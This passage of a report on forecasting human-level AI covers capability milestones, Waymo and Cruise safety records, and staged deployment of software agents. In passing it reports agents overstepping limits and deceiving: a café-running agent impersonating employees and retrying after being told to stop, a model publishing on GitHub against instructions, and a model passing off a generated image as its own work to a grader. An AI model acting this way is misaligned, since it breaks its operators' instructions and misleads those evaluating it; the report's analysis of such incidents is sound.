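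A lower standard of quality would also make the milestone easier to reach and less informative. Mertens and colleagues project that models will soon complete most text-based tasks, but only at minimally sufficient quality. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers warn that widespread automation may still be some way off where people can't tolerate errors. Someone who expects machine intelligence to arrive late could therefore accept the whole projection without changing their forecast.

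### Learning that lasts

People get better at a job by doing it. METR's small comparison gives an idea of how much, since maintainers who knew the code finished tasks 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI agents do badly on long, open-ended projects, even when they beat experts on single tasks, partly because they learn poorly on the job and have inflexible long-term memory.

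To test for lasting learning, an employer could run an agent in one job for three months and then give it new tasks from that job. A fresh copy of the same model would do the same tasks with access to the company's ordinary documents. Under the threshold proposed here, the experienced agent passes if it makes at most half as many errors as the fresh copy. Using the same model for both keeps improvements in newer models from affecting the result.

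No published trial does this, but some experiments come close. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to Wiblin, the agent hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered the coffee on time. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a San Francisco shop, also run by an agent, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so a loss in the opening months is weak evidence against the agents. Wiblin says that if such shops made a profit in competition with human managers, he would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

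Tests with simulated businesses are cheaper to repeat. In Vending-Bench 2, models start with $500 and run an imaginary vending machine. Over the past year, their final balance has risen from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could exceed $60,000. But the best strategy involves ruthless bargaining, and some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

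Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has the most fundamental explanation for such failures. He says that intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models have at best a primitive form of each. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes machines built around a *world model*, which would let them predict the consequences of their actions and plan ahead. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun compared the data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries perhaps 20 megabytes per second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. The text used to train a large model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much.

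The comparison shows that text leaves out a great deal, but bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to reason and plan.

Recent events also count against the strong version of LeCun's claim. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would need lasting learning or a new architecture before they could do significant work. After Claude Opus 4.5 was released, programmers began handing it whole projects. Wiblin knows of no progress on lasting learning in that period and attributes the improvement to more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning. LeCun's supporters can answer that programming gives unusually clear feedback, so success there proves little about whether AI can do the work in shops or kitchens.

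LeCun's view is about a method rather than a date. If language models stall and another kind of system succeeds in 2035, both he and the early forecasts would be right. A failed learning test also proves little by itself, because longer memory files or frequent retraining may be good enough.

### Paid remote projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best existing test of whether AI can do whole pieces of paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's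 version as at least as good.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, best at the launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

These scores come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which gives no confidence interval. With 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's score between about 11% and 20%. The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1%, which is well within that range.

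Part of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the three newest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. The budget per project rose from $30 at the launch to $50 for most of the newer models and $150 for Fable 5. Better tools are part of real progress, because employers can use them too, but they can't improve so abruptly every year.

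If the odds of success kept growing as fast as they did in the eight months after the launch, the best model would complete half the projects in early 2027 and 90% by about the end of that year. On the early view, the score should therefore exceed 50% by the end of 2027 (proposed here). On the late view, scores will stall once agents have finished the projects that suit them. The result would be direct evidence of how far skills learned from checkable work carry over to other work, because computers cannot yet judge most of these projects reliably.

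Trends in time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, are a poor basis for predicting when AI will do remote work in general. In the index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music.

Progress on the index could look faster than it is if AI graded the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave it. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model to notice the substitution. This is a reason for caution about GDPval,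 OpenAI's set of well-specified office tasks. AI graders now prefer the human's answer to Fable 5's on less than 5% of those tasks.

A high score would still leave much of remote work untested. The designers excluded projects that involve talking to the client and those whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. Hong's trial at Epoch AI comes closer to testing that, and no model in it met the standard for an employee.

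### Physical work in unfamiliar places

HLMI includes physical work, so a robot that works only in its own laboratory is little evidence of it. A suitable test would send robots into 100 homes that their developers have never seen. In each home, an independent examiner would choose ten ordinary jobs, such as folding laundry or clearing a kitchen. The robots would pass if they finished 90% of the jobs without damage and without a remote operator (proposed here). Wiring a house would be a stronger test, but failures would be more dangerous.

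In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its model π0.5 had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Performance improved as the training data covered more homes. With about a hundred, the model did almost as well in a new home as a model that had been trained there. This preliminary result is promising for the early view, which depends on that kind of generalisation. However, tidying is much easier than repairing a boiler, and the company said the robots still made plenty of mistakes.

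People who forecast early dates expect better AI to speed up robotics, so that robots could pass the household test by about 2032. Those who forecast late dates expect each new kind of job to need its own large collection of physical data, which isn't available on the internet. A video of a robot succeeding does little to show which view is right, because viewers can't see the failed attempts, how the room was chosen or whether a person was steering. The robot may also cost more than the worker it replaces, and if so it doesn't count towards HLMI.

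Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which could outlive humanity, is the most demanding milestone of this kind. In January 2026, she thought it might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Many people would find that absurd, which is why she considers it useful to forecast. It comes too late to be an early warning, because most other questions in this field would be answered by then. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still involved are replaceable. Parts of self-sufficiency would make better milestones. One proposed here is a power station running for a year with robots doing all the maintenance.

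### Productivity, employment and growth

If machines could do most work cheaply, the effect should eventually appear in national statistics. One threshold, proposed here, is growth in American labour productivity averaging at least 4% a year over three years, compared with roughly 3% during the internet boom. So far AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment.

AI's effects are visible in some labour markets. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 2.3 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' qualifications, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with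 Upwork, instead emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both findings can be true, because clients may buy less routine writing and more help with AI. Neither comes close to showing that machines can replace freelancers in general.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think economic effects will take decades even if capabilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from the adoption of those products. Organisations have to change how they work to use a new technology, and they move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work, not just replace the steam engine.

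AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected, so at least some customers are not waiting decades to adopt AI. AI may also transform its own development without being widely adopted. Cotra expects only short delays inside the AI industry, because its companies already automate whatever they can. Kan and colleagues likewise expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors.

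The argument that adoption will be slow has little bearing on the survey date for HLMI, because respondents were estimating when it would be feasible. It matters much more for forecasts of jobs and growth. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers need experience from real use to make AI reliable. If they are right, slow adoption would delay capability too.

A large, sustained rise in productivity would be strong evidence for early dates, but the lack of one by 2030 would be only weak evidence for late dates, because the early view allows for several years of delay. Productivity is a better measure than GDP alone, since the industry's spending on data centres adds to GDP whether or not the machines prove useful.

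### Results that would push the dates later

Forecasts should be tested against milestones that would support sceptics if reached, as well as those that would weaken enthusiasts' case if missed. The clearest milestone for sceptics would be a sustained flattening of capability trends. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 166 in September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year it would be 194 in September 2028. This report proposes a threshold of 180, because a best score below that in September 2028 would mean that progress had averaged less than half the recent rate for two years.

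The test needs two years because shorter periods have misled careful observers. When Anthropic released Mythos, the company's internal version of the index showed six months of progress in three. Over the next two months, progress seemed to return to the old pace, and in July Wiblin took this as evidence that an unusually large model had caused a single jump. In November, however, METR's audit found a sustained acceleration. Saturated benchmarks or a deliberate pause could also produce a false flattening, so anyone applying the test should check for both.

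Not all forecasters with late dates expect a slowdown by 2028. Wiblin thinks it would be reasonable to expect one after about 2030, once AI can no longer grow by diverting chips from other products. A second check in 2032 would test that argument better.

Late dates would also look more likely if the speed-up in AI research faded while AI did more of the work. Suppose AI leads more than half of Anthropic's research for a full year, and progress is still less than twice as fast as before October 2025 (a threshold proposed here). This would suggest that limited computing power or harder problems were offsetting the extra labour. There is some precedent for this. An AI researcher told Wiblin that work which took a year of his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. Yet the field progressed at a roughly constant rate over that decade. Wiblin thinks that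 a company which replaced all its staff with AI might progress only twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast.

If the share of research that is automated rose while the pace of progress stayed steady, that would contradict the models in which automation is the main driver of progress. Either observation alone is easy to explain away. A forecaster who wants to be held accountable could state now how likely she thinks rapid acceleration is if the share passes 50%.

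Robotics could supply the third result. If robots still fail in unfamiliar homes in 2032, after several years of rapid progress in software, advances in AI research are not spreading to physical work as the early view requires. The failure would be stronger evidence if companies had trained robots on thousands of homes than if they had lost interest. It would push back forecasts for HLMI and Cotra's self-sufficient population, but not for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition excludes physical tasks.

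The table gives a date for checking each result. All the dates and thresholds are this report's proposals, except the 50% share of automated research, which comes from Sarma and colleagues.

| Milestone | Check at the end of | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept 8 of 40 papers by an unaided AI | 2028 | Much earlier | Somewhat later |
| AI substantially automates over 50% of AI research | 2028 | Earlier, if progress also speeds up | Somewhat later |
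| 95% success on two-week tasks in three fields | 2029 | Much earlier | Later |
| Agent halves its errors after three months in a job | 2029 | Earlier | Little change if agents succeed without it |
| Over 50% on the Remote Labor Index | 2027 | Earlier for remote work | Somewhat later |
| Robots finish 90% of jobs in 100 unfamiliar homes | 2032 | Much earlier for HLMI | Later for HLMI |
| American productivity grows 4% a year for three years | 2032 | Much earlier | Little change |
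| Best Epoch Capabilities Index score stays below 180 | 2028 (September) | Later | Little change, since many people with late dates also expect growth |
| AI leads most of Anthropic's research for a year, with progress less than twice as fast | 2029 | Later | Earlier, if progress is at least twice as fast |

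## Driverless cars: a record of deployment in limited areas

Companies can let machines act alone in limited settings long before any of these milestones is reached. Driverless cars provide the longest public record of this. Alphabet's Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now carries passengers without a driver in 14 American cities. Its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, followed a similar path until California suspended its driverless permits in 2023.

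### Operating domains and levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International. A car's *operational design domain*, or operating domain, is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself. It can specify streets, types of road, speeds, times of day and weather. The standard also defines six levels of automation:

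| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | Nothing |

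Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers.

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the operating domain. Level 4 can include anything from a shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace to a car that drives itself on almost every road in the country. A car that steers itself across a continent is still at Level 2 if someone has to watch it, so a higher level doesn't always mean a more capable car.

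### California's permits

In California a company tests its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer them to the public. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the company must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

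Robotaxi companies need a second set of permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the April rules left these requirements unchanged. A company can therefore have permission to run empty cars on a street before it may sell rides there.

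Permits can also limit where, when and how fast driverless cars operate. In 2021 the DMV allowed Cruise to deploy them only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour.

### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Its expansion then sped up. By February 2026 it operated in ten metropolitan areas and provided more than 400,000 trips a week, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). By September it had reached 14 cities and had more than 4,000 vehicles, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026).

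Waymo follows a similar sequence in each city. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees without one, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas, the invited stage lasted from February to August 2026 and nearly 150,000 people took rides, according to Waymo. Freeways were a separate step there, and Waymo tested driverless cars on them before carrying passengers.

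A city's service area also grows after launch. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The company also plans to open in Munich, and in London and Singapore, where its cars will have to drive on the left.

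Waymo's ridership grew quickly, but growth slowed after April 2025. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million weekly rides by early 2026 if that pace continued. Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, so the doubling time since April 2025 was about 15 months.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

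In 2025, Waymo's researchers published their latest peer-reviewed comparison of the company's cars with human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles driven without anyone behind the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

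The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. At Waymo's benchmark of about 0.21 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. Two crashes are consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 (a 95% interval from the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events). The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

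Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The table shows crash counts reconstructed from the published reductions, with approximate 95% intervals that leave out any uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
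| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Front-to-rear, with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Some happen when people drive into the back of a Waymo. In Denver in August, a driver pushed another car into a stopped Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported that the police blamed the driver for following too closely, but that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason.

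The human baseline comes from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. The human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Using the five-area average of 3.77 for both cities would make Waymo look worse than it is in San Francisco and better than it is in Phoenix.

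Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure is less reliable because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it labels the case "unknown" if it can't obtain one in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

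Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models and 92% fewer than all drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

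The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, examined Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. After it removed incidents that a person wouldn't normally report to the police, 64 crashes remained in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 68% fewer than human drivers would have over the same distance (interval 59–75%). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where it had driven little. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

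*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's that the biggest reductions are at intersections and in crashes that involve no other vehicle. But without mileage, they can't show how often driverless cars crash.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't cover driving in snow, because none of the five areas in the comparison gets much. It also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a comparison.

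### How many miles would prove that the cars kill fewer people

Traffic deaths are so rare that even Waymo's record is short for measuring how often they occur. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, the death rate for human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles.

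Suppose a car has a small probability F of causing or suffering a fatality in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). To claim with 95% confidence that F is no higher than the human rate, a company needs a record so long that a fleet with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / F ≈ 3 / F

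If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate like this to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal the first target, but the calculation assumes no deaths. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving a Waymo by late August 2026. In two of them, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a car hit a man in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo. Each death raises the distance required:

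| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Excluding these deaths because Waymo was not at fault would make the comparison unfair, since the human rate includes all road deaths, whoever caused them. A fair comparison would also have to exclude deaths in crashes where the human driver was not at fault. Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths, because it has not driven far enough to detect one.

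Less severe events provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. The same formula gives these distances for a record with no events at all:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The 50,000 miles of testing that California requires are far too few by this standard. If a car completed them without a crash, regulators could conclude only that it crashes no more than about 30 times as often as people do. The required miles can expose obvious faults, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

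Injury rates also predict death rates only if the crashes of driverless cars have roughly the same mix of severity as those of human drivers. A car that never has minor collisions in traffic but occasionally drives at speed into a road crew could have an excellent injury record until the first such crash.

Companies also know something about a car's safety before it drives on public roads. A safety researcher raised this objection to Kalra and Paddock in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a specialist mailing list. He argued that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose a new car is either ten times safer than a human driver or twice as dangerous, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. Someone who began with even odds should now give a 74% chance that it is the safer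 kind, and someone who began at 95% should be at 98%. Most of the second person's confidence comes from design reviews and simulations rather than road driving, so it is misplaced if those were poor.

### Why new software and new roads weaken the record

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since the driverless service began. Splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare, but miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Miles driven in one area are likewise limited as evidence about a new one that differs from it.

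Insurers handle a similar problem with new customers by giving each customer's own record a weight called its *credibility*. A standard formula sets this weight at n / (n + k), where n is the amount of experience and k reflects how much customers differ from one another. If k were 20 million miles for a new city, the first 5 million miles there would get a weight of 20%, and experience from other cities would get the other 80%. But this works only if the new setting resembles the old ones. When Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in late 2025, it had hundreds of times more comparable miles on city streets than on freeways, and its street record was a poor guide to what went wrong on freeways.

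In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times. The company restricted freeway driving, changed its procedures and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It updated the software of 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

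The update did not stop Waymo's cars from entering construction zones, and in November the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways. Waymo then halted freeway service throughout the United States and issued another recall before it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Even complete crash statistics would therefore not have revealed the problem.

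A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had stopped for an officer but moved again when something blocked its view of him, and it had a collision. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, but some Waymos slowed or stopped and then drove on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now handled such situations better than people. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations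 had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA is also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

A limited operating domain makes such faults easier to contain. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed but still drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the company changed its maps and weather rules that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood, though it had not yet worked out a permanent fix. Waymo could do this in hours because it owns the whole fleet and controls where each car goes. A company that had sold the cars to private owners would have found it much harder.

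### Cruise's suspension

On 10 August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and the company agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her before it stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

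Cruise met officials from the DMV the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings with officials, but connection problems had probably stopped some officials from seeing it properly. Staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. Cruise also left it out of a written report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

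On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which put it back at the first stage of the sequence. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

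The permit system let the DMV stop the cars immediately, without first proving that they crashed more often than human drivers. But the DMV depended on information from Cruise, and about three weeks passed between the collision and the suspension. Outsiders couldn't have judged Cruise from its crash record either. The insurers' institute counted 50 crashes involving Cruise that a human driver would probably have reported, but it couldn't calculate a rate because companies don't have to publish their mileage nationally and Cruise didn't.

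California has since changed its rules to require companies to report more data, including miles driven, system failures and hard braking. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. It imposed such a restriction when it banned Waymo from driving on freeways, and the company's cars kept running on city streets.

### Forecasts of cars that drive anywhere

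In the 2010s the people building these cars expected them much sooner:

- Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years.
- Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial ride services by 2021.
- Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.
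- In 2018 Waymo planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over two years, enough for a million trips a day.

How late these forecasts were depends on the operating domain. If Brin meant a service that anyone could use somewhere, he was three years too early, because Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If he meant a car that could replace an ordinary person's car on any trip, none exists nine years after his deadline. Tesla offers driverless rides in several cities, and Waymo's fleet is about a fifth of the size it planned for 2020.

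By 2015 Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained person ready to take over, and had been in only 11 crashes. This early record was encouraging because the cars drove mostly in ordinary traffic and met few of the unusual situations that now cause recalls.

A simple model shows how slowly a small fleet encounters unusual situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. After 1.3 million miles, a fleet will have met only about 120 of them and will meet a new kind about every 11,000 miles. After 50 million miles, about seven kinds will remain, and the fleet will meet a new one about every 1.5 million miles. Real situations vary widely in frequency, so the rarest would take even longer to meet. Simulation can help only with situations that engineers have already thought of.

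Driverless cars were delayed partly by technical difficulty, but also because sensors were expensive, companies had to obtain permits, and investors gave up on several projects, including Cruise. Driving also leaves unusually little room for error, because a mistake can kill someone before anybody can correct it. Where people can check a machine's work before using it, machines may move from a narrow setting to a wider one faster than cars did.

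The delay is therefore better evidence of how large the gap is between limited and open settings than of how long it will last elsewhere. A 2015 forecast based on Google's test drives would have been far too optimistic about when cars could drive anywhere. Waymo served the public in two cities in 2022 and added twelve more over the next four years, probably more than a forecast based on those two cities would have predicted.

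## Deploying software agents in stages

The operating domain of a driverless car consists mostly of roads, speeds and weather. A software agent (a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks) needs other kinds of limits, because it may be able to reach a bank account or another company's servers within seconds.

### What people can limit

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. The action-space is everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how much it decides by itself, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person must approve its actions. An agent that follows a strict script has little autonomy, but if it can delete the company's database, it could do far more damage than a highly autonomous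 agent that can only change a copy of some data.

| Limit | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A document reader | A whole computer and browser |
| Data | Invented records | Customers' real records |
| Network access | None | The open internet |
| Spending | Nothing | Payments up to a large daily cap |
| Running time | Minutes | Days or weeks |
| Copies | One | Hundreds that can exchange messages |
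| Reversibility | Drafts that a person can discard | Payments, deletions, publications |
| Users | A few trained employees | Anyone with an account |

IMDA discusses tools, data, outside systems and reversibility. The limits on running time, copies and users are based mainly on what companies restricted, or failed to restrict, in 2026.

Judging whether an agent's action can be undone is harder than it looks, because removing a post doesn't take back information that people have already read. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published a new training method on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite instructions to post results only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people competing on the same benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record entries used it.

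Limits also need regular checks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a company that gives a purchase-approving agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over one minor tool then gains all of the agent's permissions, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent. The agencies recommend *least privilege*, giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

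A limit is most reliable when something other than the agent enforces it. An instruction not to spend more than €200 works only if the agent follows it, but a bank that rejects larger payments will stop the agent even if it ignores the instruction.

### Five items for each stage

A company can define a stage of deployment in writing with five items:

1. **Operating domain:** the tasks the agent may do, and the setting of each limit in the table.
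2. **Evidence needed to enter:** tests showing that the limits, the monitoring and the means of stopping the agent all work.
3. **Monitoring:** what the company records, who or what reviews it, and how quickly.
4. **Evidence needed to widen:** the record that the agent must build up inside the stage before it gets more freedom.
5. **Triggers for withdrawal:** the events that end the stage, and the person who must act on them.

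This scheme combines existing ideas, and no company or regulator uses it in exactly this form. The operating domain comes from driverless cars and from IMDA's advice to set an agent's boundaries at the planning stage. IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously. The idea of requiring evidence before entry comes partly from company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model needs.

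The EU's *regulatory sandboxes* contain most of the five items. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan that the two have agreed. The regulator can suspend the tests if they reveal a serious risk that the company can't reduce. At the end it writes a report, which the company can use to help show that its product meets the law. (Engineers use "sandbox" for something else, a computing environment closed off from other systems.)

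Chan and colleagues propose that companies monitor their AI systems by keeping lists of what the systems have permission to do, counting how often they subvert safeguards, and checking afterward how many errors human reviewers missed.

### One agent in three stages

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The figures in the table are illustrative.

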